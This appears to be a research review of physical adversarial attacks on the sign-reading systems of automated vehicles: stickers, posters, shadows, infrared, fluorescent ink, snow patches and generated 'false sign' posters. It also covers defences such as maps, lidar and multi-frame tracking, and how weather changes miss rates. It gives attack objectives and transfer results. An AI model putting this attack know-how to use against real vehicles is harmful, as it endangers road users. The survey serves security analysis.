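NPS, the non-printability score, deals with the printer. A computer can specify colours that no ink reproduces. If P is the set of colours the printer can produce and R the set of colours in the pattern, then

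$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p\in R}\;\prod_{p'\in P} |\hat p - p'|$$

The penalty for each colour in the pattern is the product of its distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the penalty is zero. A colour far from every printable colour adds a large penalty.

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average of the loss over many images of the sign, and this averaging makes the pattern robust. Some images are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are copies that software has cropped, brightened or distorted. The function T applies the same distortion to the pattern as to the sign, so if the sign appears tilted, the pattern does too.

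Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 90% in the first of three photographs and 2% in the other two, for losses of 0.1, 4 and 4. A second pattern gives it 45% in all three, for a loss of 0.8 each time. The method selects the second pattern because its average loss is 0.8, compared with 2.7 for the first. The second pattern never reaches 90%, but its effect stays consistent as the camera moves.

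Eykholt and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers they had trained themselves. The first was trained to recognise 17 American signs and was 91% accurate. In the laboratory, they photographed an altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. With one set of black and white stickers, the classifier labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and tested the classifier on every tenth frame. It gave the wrong label in 84.8% of those frames, but labelled an unaltered sign correctly in every frame. A printed poster that covered the whole sign produced a wrong label in every laboratory photograph and drive-by frame. Stickers designed for the second classifier did so in 80% of laboratory photographs and 87.5% of drive-by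 frames.

These success rates are the share of single frames in which the attack works. Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames, but the vote would not help if more than four in five frames were wrong in the same way.

In the laboratory, confidence in the wrong answer, "speed limit 45", ranged from 37% to 79% with the successful stickers. It reached the 0.75 threshold of the NIST simulations in only 4 of the 15 photographs, so a system with that threshold would mostly have reported no sign at all. For a stop sign, that is hardly better, because the vehicle still has no instruction to stop.

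The tests were also easier than real driving because the network never had to find the sign. The researchers cropped every frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the first classifier misclassified the sign in 90% of cases and chose the attacker's label in 70%. They did not control the lighting or test the effect of weather.

### Hiding a sign from a detector

A vehicle's detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, which makes it harder to fool than a classifier. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two common detectors still found the signs that had fooled a classifier. Within months, two groups had designed attacks against detectors.

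Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, chose YOLO v2 as their target. It divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 boxes, and a single one that contains a confident "stop sign" is enough to defeat the attacker. The group therefore replaced the loss with the highest stop sign probability P in any box b of any cell s:

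$$J_d(x,y) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P\big(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here y is the label "stop sign". Once this maximum falls below the detection threshold, the detector no longer reports the sign. An alteration that does this to a real sign is called a hiding attack. The group also placed and rotated the sign at random during the search, because early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image. They penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels because smoother patterns worked from further away.

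They filmed the altered signs and tested a transfer attack by running the same videos through a second detector, Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the alterations. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

| Alteration and setting | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
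| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The attack was weakest in the most realistic combination, stickers outdoors against an unfamiliar detector, where it failed in four frames out of five. Even this result may overstate the attack's success, because the Faster R-CNN software discarded any detection below 80% confidence.

The short distances also limit the result. Each recording began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign, but a vehicle travelling at 35 mph needs 34 m for a hard stop on a dry road. The experiment therefore covered only the last part of the approach, when it is too late to stop at the sign. The videos do not show whether the alterations also worked at 35 or 50 m.

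The second attack does better on that point. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*. They averaged the loss over every region the detector proposed, then averaged again over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations. The second average, called Expectation over Transformation, does the same job as the average in Robust Physical Perturbations. They kept the word STOP readable, but the signs were conspicuous, and they conceded that a person would probably notice them.

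In the road test, a car drove towards an altered sign and a real one standing side by side in a car park, starting about 200 feet (61 m) away and travelling at 5 to 15 mph. It made three drives, each with a different design of altered sign. The detector found the real sign in every frame but recognised the altered one in only 1 of 1,217. In some of the other frames it labelled the altered sign "person" or "sports ball", depending on the design, but in most it reported nothing where that sign stood.

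This is the most convincing of the early results. The real sign served as a control in the same frames, which rules out distance and poor light as the cause of the misses. The drive also began far enough away to include the point where a vehicle at town speeds must brake. A tracker could not have made up for these misses, because it had almost no detections to link. But the attack was white-box, and in the laboratory, fainter versions of the three designs hid the stop sign from the detector or changed its label in only 13% to 53% of photographs, compared with 73% to 93% for the conspicuous versions.

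### Shadows, light and leaves

Much of the later work tries to make the alteration harder for people to notice. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) replaces the sticker with a shadow, which leaves nothing on the sign afterwards. Classifiers misread 98% of the signs in one test set and 90% in another, and were wrong more than 95% of the time in real-world tests with a moving camera. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* uses a leaf, which would look like it had landed there naturally even to somebody who inspected the sign.

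Other attacks add light. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) lists infrared spots, laser lines and projected graffiti alongside artificial shadows. People can't see infrared light, but many cameras record it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) adds an attack on the camera's shutter. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a light that flickers fast enough is on for some rows and off for others. This leaves stripes in the picture that a person at the roadside never sees.

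These methods lack much of what made the sticker worrying. Tsuruoka and colleagues point out that projection needs bulky equipment and that one earlier laser attack needed somebody within 25 m of the sign. In *The Fluorescent Veil*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) use fluorescent ink, which is hard to see until ultraviolet light falls on it. They acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper that the ultraviolet lamp has to stand fairly close to the sign.

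Tsuruoka and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of stickers and light. Their patches match the colour of the sign by day and reflect a vehicle's headlights back at it by night, so the attacker does not have to be present. People rated these signs at 2.0 on average, close to the 1.8 for unaltered ones.

The group then drove a car towards altered signs in the dark at 5, 15 and 25 km/h and analysed the video with a detector and a classifier. When the car was 35 to 50 m from a stop sign, the attack worked in at least 87% of frames at every speed. The attack weakened at closer range, and at 25 km/h and 15 to 20 m it fooled the detector in 45% of frames and the classifier in 28%. On a speed limit sign, it worked in at least 96% of frames at every distance.

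Whether a vehicle can still stop once the patch's effect fades depends on its speed. At 25 km/h, a vehicle that reacts in 0.9 seconds and brakes moderately needs about 13 m, so it can still stop if it recognises the sign at 15 to 20 m. At 35 mph it needs 34 m even when braking hard, so it would recognise the sign too late. The group did not drive that fast, for safety reasons, so the result for 35 mph is an extrapolation.

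### How much the attacker must know

Carmakers do not publish their networks, so an attacker must copy or reconstruct a particular car's network before mounting a white-box attack on it. Eykholt and colleagues argued in a 2017 paper that this is feasible because an attacker can closely approximate the network by reverse engineering a vehicle. One reconstruction could also be used against thousands of cars, since that many may run the same software. Without a reconstruction or copy, the attacker has to design the alteration on another network and hope that it also works on the car's.

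For a long time, stop signs altered to fool one detector mostly did not fool others. Chen and colleagues tested 15 laboratory photographs of each of their designs on seven other detectors, for 105 attempts per design. The detectors still found the stop sign in 60 attempts with the most transferable design, 75 with the second and 102 with the third. Results varied widely between detectors. One found the first design's stop sign in only one of the 15 photographs, and another found it in all of them.

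In work from 2025, Ji and colleagues generated narrow patterns that follow the edge of a sign and leave its symbol uncovered. When printed and photographed, the patterns fooled the classifier they were designed for in 78.3% of cases and three others in 43% to 52%. But the signs were printed on A4 paper and photographed from only 0.5 to 1.5 m away. Even if a printed sign filled the width of the sheet, at 1.5 m it would look as large as a full-size stop sign at about 5 m, and the success rate was already falling with distance. The classifiers also received images already cropped to the sign. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the patterns would work on a sign 50 m down the road.

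Tsuruoka and colleagues found that training data can affect how easily a detector is fooled more than the network's design does. Stop sign patches made for one detector worked against it in 90% of simulated cases, and in 55% against a detector of another design trained on the same images. They never worked against a detector of the same design trained on different images. Even patches made for that detector succeeded at most 5% of the time. The group suspects that it was harder to fool because it was trained on only two kinds of sign and so learned each more robustly. If so, a system trained on hundreds of signs may be easier to fool.

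The best transfer so far comes from an appearing attack, a pattern that makes the system report a sign that is not there. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues did this with stickers on a wall, which worked in 25% to 79% of frames, and called the result preliminary. Ma and colleagues start with a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from written descriptions. They adjust its picture until a detector reports a stop sign or speed limit sign, while keeping the picture from looking like a sign to people. The result could pass for a logo or street art on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The search takes 27 minutes on one graphics processor.

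Ma and colleagues designed their images on the detector YOLO v5 and printed them as posters. In sunlight, from up to 30 m away, the false stop sign fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. An older attack, which adjusts pixels one by one, fooled the detector it was designed for in 98.6% of simulated scenes, but fooled seven others in only 0.5% to 20.4%. The generated images also worked on two commercially available cars. The researchers say they do not understand why the images transfer so well. One plausible reason is that a picture with the broad shape and colours of a stop sign exploits features that all the detectors share, whereas fine pixel patterns exploit features specific to one detector.

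The poster only partly deceived people. Of 121 people, 21% thought that the image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in everyday life. An attacker benefits when few people see a real sign, but also needs the poster to look ordinary, and most people would still find it strange.

An appearing attack is also easier than a hiding attack. Many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to suppress it in nearly every frame, while a short run of detections may be enough to create a false one. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, a vehicle stopped unnecessarily for the poster in all ten runs. It never did so in the runs with older attacks, which the detector picked up only at short range.

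### Altered signs in darkness, rain and snow

Bad weather could help or hinder an attacker. Fog reduces the contrast of the sign and the sticker by the same factor, so in principle it favours neither. Blur and noise destroy fine detail first, so they should disrupt most attack patterns before they obscure the coarser shape and colour of a stop sign. The 2018 experiments support this. Eykholt and colleagues observed that the alterations stopped working when poor light, distance or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering visible, but they give no measurements.

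A vehicle can still be unsafe when an attack fails in this way. Fog thick enough to wash out the sticker may also hide the sign, and when the detector's confidence is already low, a weaker attack can push it below the detection threshold. The outcome depends on whether the pattern or the sign becomes unreadable first as the weather worsens, which will differ between attacks.

Researchers have measured how light affects at least some attacks. The table gives success rates at different light levels, in lux. Full sun in these tests was about 18,000 lux.

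| Attack | Light at the sign | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False stop sign (Ma and colleagues) | Sun, 18,000 lux | 85.4% |
| | Cloud, 7,000 lux | 74.7% |
| | Night, 80 lux | 47.8% |
| False 5 km/h limit (Ma and colleagues) | Sun, cloud or night | 96.6% to 98.8% |
| Headlight patch on a stop sign (Tsuruoka and colleagues) | 1,170 lux | 41.5% |
| | 900 lux, about 20 minutes before sunset | 85.9% |
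| | 530 lux, about 10 minutes before sunset | 100% |
| Headlight patch on a speed limit sign (Tsuruoka and colleagues) | Up to 4,000 lux | Over 90% |

Darkness therefore weakens some attacks and enables others. It helps fluorescent ink, as it does the headlight patches. The ink's hiding attacks succeed more than 80% of the time at night but do poorly above 2,000 lux. Shadow attacks presumably need strong light. An attacker would have to choose a method that works both day and night, or accept one that works for only part of the day.

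Tests in rain and snow are much rarer. Tsuruoka and colleagues ran their light-level experiments in clear weather, and Ma and colleagues tested in sun, under cloud and at night. Tsuruoka and colleagues claim that their patches would work in rain, reasoning that overcast or rainy weather gives only about 100 lux. They considered only brightness, and their figure looks far too low for an ordinary grey day. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux under cloud, and at that level the stop sign patch would almost certainly fail. A film of water on the sign could also change how it reflects headlights, and drops on the windscreen would blur the camera's image.

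Rain and snow would also make a partly successful attack more dangerous by lengthening the braking distance. A patch that hides a stop sign at 35 m but not at 20 m is a minor problem for a slow vehicle on dry asphalt. On a slippery road, where a vehicle at 35 mph needs 75 m to stop, the same patch would cause it to cross the stop line.

An attacker can also use snow. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes a search for places on a sign where patches of snow make a classifier misread it, and reports that the method works on many types of sign. The patches are easy to see, but nobody would suspect an attack. The security view is close here to the view that weather is the main danger, because a storm can put snow in the same places by chance. However, the search finds the worst arrangement and does not measure how often real snow lands in one that is nearly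 as bad, which matters to every vehicle on the road in winter.

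## The view that a complete vehicle is hard to fool

Sceptics accept that a printed pattern can make a neural network misread a sign, but they doubt that it can make a vehicle disobey the sign. A vehicle photographs the sign dozens of times as it approaches, may have the sign on a stored map, and may carry sensors that the pattern does not affect. An attacker has to overcome all of these safeguards on the same approach.

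### A sign seen from many distances

Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois first made this argument in July 2017, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They objected that earlier physical tests had used a single close-up photograph of each altered image. As a car approaches a sign, the pattern changes in size and angle from frame to frame. If the pattern fools the detector only at certain distances, the detector will read the sign correctly at the others.

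They proposed a rolling majority vote, in which the software accepts the answer that most of the recent frames support. An alteration might fool the software only when the vehicle is between 20 and 25 m from the sign. At 35 mph the vehicle covers those 5 metres in a third of a second, so the software would misread six or seven frames from a camera running at 20 frames a second. A majority of the last 15 frames is eight, so the wrong answer would never win the vote.

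To test the idea, they took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car and used 100 of them to attack the YOLO detector. They altered the signs using three methods: the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in small steps, and L-BFGS, a search designed to keep the change small. They then printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from two distances and ran the detector again.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
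|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 m the alterations no longer made a difference, as the sceptics expected. But the detector also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the test could reveal little harm from the alterations. At 0.5 m, two of the methods roughly halved the detection rate. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who did much of the early work on adversarial examples, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* quotes him as saying that the alterations "do clearly interfere" with the detector.

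One result went against the idea that distance protects the detector. The group had also designed patterns against a classifier, using the other 30 signs. The fast gradient versions of these cut detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m, but from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. The sample was small, and 7% of it is only two signs, but Lu and colleagues suggested, plausibly, that a camera could still make out these patterns from further away because they were coarser.

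The road test came closer to real driving. The group printed altered versions of three signs as posters, fixed them to a real stop sign one at a time, and drove a Lincoln MKZ towards them with a webcam on the windscreen and YOLO running in the car. The detector labelled one altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and labelled it correctly in all the others. Otherwise, it recognised the altered signs about as well as unaltered printed ones. The camera recorded only two frames a second, which would be one every 8 m at 35 mph.

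The attacks were also weak. None of the three methods looked for a pattern that would work from several viewpoints. The attack on YOLO tried to suppress the detector's entire output, including its scores for 79 other kinds of object, and the group conceded that this wasted effort on outputs unrelated to the stop sign. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that patterns designed for one view tend to fail in others.

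Athalye (2017) replied within a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post from the AI company OpenAI. The post began with a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right answer, as the sceptics would predict. Athalye then used Expectation over Transformation, the averaging technique that Chen and colleagues later adapted for stop signs, to make a picture that fooled the classifier at random sizes, rotations and positions. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) set out the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The result left the question open for stop signs, because the target was a classifier and the cat filled the picture. David Forsyth, one of the four Illinois researchers, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

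### Signs that fooled a classifier but not a detector

Eykholt and colleagues used stickers and posters to fool two classifiers from many distances and angles. In October 2017 the Illinois group ran their photographs and videos through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and reported the results in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. The group gave no counts for the videos because it considered the effect too strong to need a statistical test.

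The Illinois group argued that the pattern had seemed to work from every position largely because cropping had removed most of the differences between viewpoints. With the camera used in earlier examples, a stop sign is 30 pixels wide at 50 m and 150 pixels wide at 10 m. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each frame to the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels, so the classifier received a sign about 32 pixels wide at either distance, though the image from 50 m was less sharp. Resizing can also undo much of the distortion caused by viewing a sign at an angle. A sign viewed from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide as it is tall, and stretching the crop into a square restores its width.

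A detector has to place its own box, and it does so imprecisely. Researchers score a box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. If a box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction x of its width, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1-x}{1+x}$$

A detection usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. A box of the right size still meets this standard when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which is nearly 11 pixels on a sign 32 pixels wide. A shift that large could easily defeat an adversarial pattern that depends on its exact position in the crop. Each YOLO prediction also draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as in the classifier's crop, and some of them show the sign's surroundings, which an attacker with stickers cannot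 change.

The group also argued from theory that if a network does well on ordinary test images, there can't be many similar images that fool it, or testing would have turned some up. A pattern that fools the network from most viewpoints needs a continuous family of these rare images, one for every combination of distance and two viewing angles. It would be strange for a network's errors to match a camera's movements so closely. The researchers thought it more likely that close cropping had removed the effect of those movements.

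They overstated one point when they wrote that no application needs to classify close crops of road signs. Many sign-reading systems pass a crop from the detector to a separate classifier, so a stop sign can be detected correctly and still get the wrong label. The imprecise boxes also protect less than the group supposed, because the stickers usually still fooled one classifier after less careful cropping. Their main point, that success against a classifier is poor evidence of success against a detector, still holds. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown an alteration that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

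### Whether one alteration can work from most viewpoints

Both papers left this question open. Three members of the group, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), soon helped to answer it in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. Using 12 of the videos, they searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's highest stop sign score, averaged over all the frames. They printed three designs, stuck them to a real sign and drove past, with an ordinary stop sign nearby for comparison.

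The two milder designs fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which changed the sign drastically, fooled it much more often. The table gives the total counts for the third design across two brightness levels and two backgrounds.

| Distance from the sign | Altered sign detected | Ordinary sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 16% of frames | 56% of frames |
| Medium | 16% | 78% |
| Near | 81% | 91% |

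The comparison probably understates the attack's effect, because the altered sign was 30 inches wide and the ordinary one 20, which should have made the altered sign easier to detect. The order of the failures is also a problem for the majority vote. In July the group had expected attacks to weaken with distance, so a vehicle would start its approach with many correct frames. Here the detector missed the sign at long and medium range and found it only when the car was close, possibly too late to brake.

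Much of the altered sign's success in evading detection depended on the background. Against trees, the detector found the altered sign in 17% of frames and the ordinary one in 92%. Against the sky, the gap was much smaller, with the altered sign found in 49% of frames and the ordinary one in 63%. Chen and colleagues objected that even a person would have struggled to see the altered sign because its pattern blended so well into the background.

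Lu and colleagues had found that patterns confined to part of the sign mostly failed, so stickers were the next step. In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that their stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera was close, probably too late for a vehicle to brake safely, in their judgment. The 2018 drives by Chen and colleagues showed that one alteration can fool a detector for nearly all of a vehicle's approach to the sign, at least in a white-box attack.

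These results also resolve the theoretical puzzle of how an attack can keep working as the camera moves. The attacker searches for a pattern that fools the network from many viewpoints. Such patterns do seem to be rare, as the sceptics argued. Lu and colleagues could fool the detector on a single image with a tiny change, but needed large, obvious changes to fool it across many images. They suggest that tiny changes work by adding up many small numerical effects, which a slight zoom disrupts, while large ones work because the network recognises them as a pattern.

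The sceptics' remaining argument about detectors is more modest. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that the early attacks targeted general-purpose detectors, which recognise 80 kinds of object but only one traffic sign, the stop sign. Chen and colleagues themselves doubted that real vehicles use such detectors unchanged. Trackers also make attacks harder, but *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that carefully designed patterns could still get past them.

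### The stored map

The best argument that a complete vehicle is hard to fool is now its map, because a sticker on a sign cannot alter a map that already includes the sign. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2020) describes its maps as a memory for the vehicle that includes stop signs, crosswalks and speed limits. Waymo says it maps each new area in this detail before its vehicles start operating there. These statements, like those from manufacturers and suppliers below, are the companies' own accounts.

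Suppose an alteration to a stop sign defeats the camera on 95% of approaches and the map contains 99% of stop signs. If the attacker picks a sign at random, a vehicle that obeys its map misses the sign on fewer than 1% of approaches (95% of 1%). The same calculation applies in fog, so the map also addresses part of the concern about bad weather. But if the attacker finds out which signs are missing from the map and alters one of those, the vehicle misses it on 95% of approaches.

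New and temporary signs may be missing from a vehicle's map. Waymo says its vehicles compare what they sense with the map and automatically share any changes with the rest of the fleet, in some cases after its mapping team checks them. This shortens the time a map stays out of date, but it can't help the first vehicle to arrive. Waymo also says its vehicles respond to temporary stop signs. The camera is the main source of information about those signs, and driverless vehicles have at times driven past the extended stop arms of school buses.

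Automatic map updates could create a new weakness. When the map shows a stop sign and the camera doesn't, the cautious rule is to stop, which delays the car by a few seconds if the sign is gone. If the software instead treats repeated misses as evidence that somebody removed the sign, an attacker who alters the sign so that many vehicles miss it could eventually cause the software to delete it from the map. This attack is hypothetical, and having a person check before the software deletes any stop sign would block it.

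Cars that only assist a driver often have less backup when their cameras miss or misread a sign. Tesla warns in its manual that even its most recent map data lacks some stop signs, so its system may ignore a junction that a tree or a large vehicle hides from the cameras. It also warns that the car may not stop for temporary stop signs at roadworks. In 2023 the supplier Mobileye announced a system that reads speed limits by camera alone, without map or GPS data from other companies (Brook-Jones, 2023, *Mobileye launches camera-only Intelligent Speed Assist that meets new EU standards*). In a car with only this system, the driver can correct a misread speed limit, but there is no map to check it against.

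Map coverage is growing quickly. Mobileye also builds a map from the cameras of customers' cars, which records traffic signs as well as lanes, according to AEEmobility's *Mobileye*. Mobileye (2026) says that more than 8 million vehicles contributed data last year and that the map covers over 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe. The carmaker Stellantis plans to use it in some models from 2027. Mobileye's product page, *Road Experience Management*, contrasts the map's near-real-time updates with other firms' detailed maps, which it says change infrequently. This comparison is a sales claim, and a map that covers 95% of roads may not include 95% of their stop signs. A map made from cameras can also contain the cameras' mistakes, especially if the contributing cars run similar networks.

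### Lidar and other traffic

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. According to Waymo (2021), if a camera detects a stop sign, lidar can help the vehicle work out that it is a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. The same check should catch many appearing attacks, such as a pattern on the side of a van. It would be less effective against a false sign printed on a flat board and mounted on a pole, because the sign has the right shape and stands in a believable place.

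Lidar is less obviously useful when an attacker hides a real sign. In principle, it could detect a stop sign's eight-sided outline, which stickers don't change, but neither lidar nor radar detects the word STOP. Waymo describes cameras as the sensors for visual details such as a temporary road sign, and values radar for tracking moving objects and for bad weather.

Seeing signs from farther away may help more. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* says that the cameras on its fifth-generation system can identify stop signs more than 500 m away. In the example camera used earlier, a stop sign at that distance would be only 3 pixels wide. Making it 20 pixels wide would require a focal length of over 13,000 pixels instead of 2,000, so the claim implies far more magnification. A vehicle with such cameras gets many more chances to recognise a sign before it has to brake.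 Fine patterns may also be too small to have any effect in the early frames, though an attacker could use a coarser pattern. Many cars with driver assistance lack this equipment, and Tesla's *About Self-Driving* describes driving features that work from cameras alone.

A vehicle that misses a sign can still avoid a crash by braking for crossing traffic. The map can also help, because it records the signs that other drivers face. Waymo says its vehicles can identify when a car on the crossing road has a stop sign and react if that car is going too fast to stop. This would give some protection if an altered sign caused another vehicle not to stop.

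But sensors need a clear view of the crossing road, and authorities often put up stop signs because drivers don't have one. Suppose a hedge hides the crossing road until the vehicle is 15 m from the junction. At 35 mph, with a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, the vehicle travels 14 m before the brakes begin to act, so it could reach the junction at nearly full speed. Waymo says its vehicles slow down where they cannot see far enough, which is the right response whether or not there is a sign.

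### Why not just remove the sign?

An attacker who wants vehicles to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it. Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) used this argument to criticize much of their own field in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They pointed out that knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and on every detector. A subtle pattern takes skill to design and may fail on the network in the car. A year earlier, Quartz had suggested that a marker pen and poster board might work just as well, and mentioned a Tesla that had read a highway junction sign as a speed limit of 105 mph.

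The usual reply is that people notice a missing sign. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack can give the attacker deniability and more time before anyone detects it. Suppose 20 vulnerable cars pass a junction each day. If a road crew replaces a missing sign within a day, about 20 cars pass without it. An altered sign that stays up for two months and fools one car in three misleads about 400. The two-month figure is doubtful, because the patterns that worked best against detectors in 2017 and 2018 were also the most conspicuous.

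An attacker who only wants to cause crashes gets more from removing a sign than from altering it. Altering it suits an attacker who wants automated vehicles to fail while everybody else drives normally, perhaps to discredit a company. This motive is narrower, but removing the sign would serve it badly because the company could blame the sign's absence.

A broader form of the sabotage argument doesn't depend on motive. Signs blow over in storms, some junctions lack signs they should have, and no detector finds every sign. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers have to build vehicles that cope with these failures anyway, and a vehicle that copes with a missing sign should also cope with a hidden one. They add that a network that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less well may not be an improvement.

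A missing stop sign is hard to cope with because the junction can look just like one where the vehicle has priority. Stopping at every unsigned junction would be slow and would surprise the drivers behind. The road layout sometimes shows who should give way. Tesla says its system stops at the end of a T-junction even without a sign, provided the map shows the junction. On the through road of an unsigned T-junction, the car drives on as if it has priority. At an ordinary crossroads the layout does not show priority, so a vehicle that detects no sign needs either a map that records one or a speed low enough to stop for whatever comes into view.

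## How much does bad weather cost a complete sign-reading system?

How often a vehicle fails to detect a sign depends partly on the weather. Tests that score each image separately show large losses in recall. The better of the two detectors tested on the CURE-TSD videos, for example, lost 80% of its recall. But a vehicle's camera captures each sign in dozens of frames, and a system that combines them may lose much less. In August 2026, Lazar and colleagues published results for a system of this kind, which missed very few signs in any weather.

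### A miss ratio below 1% in rain, snow and fog

The researchers work for Qualcomm and its software firm Arriver, and they tested their own camera and lidar system on the company's private recordings. Sign faces reflect laser light strongly, as they do headlights, so they stand out in lidar data even in total darkness. The detector adds the distance and brightness of the lidar returns to the camera image and passes its detections to a tracker. The training recordings covered all the road and weather conditions in the collection.

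The test used 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries, totalling over 2,500 hours of driving. Trained annotators reviewed and corrected the labels. The system's overall miss ratio, the share of labelled signs it failed to find, was 0.49%, or about one in 200.

| Condition | Sequences | Miss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Light rain | 26,898 | 0.38% |
| Moderate rain | 5,265 | 0.34% |
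| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 0.44% |
| Light snow | 4,182 | 0.36% |
| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 0.27% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |
| Day | 145,412 | 0.67% |
| Dusk or dawn | 12,395 | 0.36% |
| Night | 63,641 | 0.17% |
| Urban roads | 95,806 | 0.32% |
| Rural roads | 69,443 | 0.66% |
| Highways | 55,819 | 1.16% |

The system performed worst in fog, probably because fog reduces contrast in the camera image and its droplets scatter laser light back to the lidar. Even so, a fleet that passes 100,000 signs would miss only about 200 more in fog than in clear weather (720 versus 520). The type of road made more difference than the weather did, with a miss ratio 3.6 times as high on highways as in towns.

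### Ten chances to see a sign

The same detector had a recall of only 0.73 on Qualcomm's hardest drives. Those drives were unusually difficult, but repeated chances also help to explain how a detector that often fails in single frames can belong to a system that rarely misses a sign. If the detector finds a sign in any one frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, it misses the sign in all n frames with probability

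$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a detector has a 30% chance of detecting a sign in each frame, and frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten frames is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. With 30 frames, it is about 0.002%. Extra frames help less if a tracker needs three detections before it accepts a sign. The system then misses 38% of signs in ten frames and 0.2% in 30.

All of this depends on the frames being independent. Suppose that snow completely covers one sign in ten, and that the detector finds the others in a third of frames. Its average is still 30% per frame, but over ten frames it now misses

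$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 11.6\%$$

of signs, four times as many as before. More frames barely help, because the covered signs stay covered and the miss rate can never fall below 10%.

Fog causes a different problem by delaying detection. If it hides each sign in the first seven frames of an approach and the detector reads the sign in the last three, the average is again 30% per frame. The detector eventually finds every sign, so its miss ratio is zero, but it may find them too late for the vehicle to stop.

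Which of these cases applies depends on what causes the errors. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for arguing that a vehicle's perception is safe, treats errors caused by rain or snow in the air as independent from frame to frame. It does not treat errors caused by an object's surface as independent, because the surface is the same in every frame. Independence is a reasonable assumption for falling drops and flakes, which move between frames, but not for a drop that stays on the windscreen or snow stuck to a sign.

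*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that the length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect on collisions than the share of frames with a detection. Raising that share reduced collisions only up to about 75%. A sign is not a moving hazard like the car ahead, but a long gap just before the braking point is dangerous in both cases.

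### Does slower driving explain the results?

Surprisingly, the system missed fewer signs in moderate rain and heavy snow than in clear weather. Lazar and colleagues attribute this to slower driving, which gives the camera more frames of each sign.

Drivers slow down in bad weather. According to FHWA's *Road Weather Management Program*, heavy rain lowers average freeway speeds by 3% to 16% and heavy snow by 5% to 40%. On main roads with traffic lights, speeds fall by 10% to 25% on wet pavement and by 30% to 40% on snow or slush. A vehicle that slows by 25% records a third more frames of each sign.

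If misses in different frames were independent, just 8% more frames would cut the miss ratio from 0.52% to the 0.34% measured in moderate rain. The difference between towns and highways suggests that extra frames help less than that. If highway traffic moves twice as fast as town traffic, the camera records half as many frames per sign. With independent misses, the urban miss ratio of 0.32% would then rise to 5.7% on highways, but the measured figure was 1.16%. Larger highway signs account for some of this gap, but many of the misses probably had causes that lasted for much of the approach.

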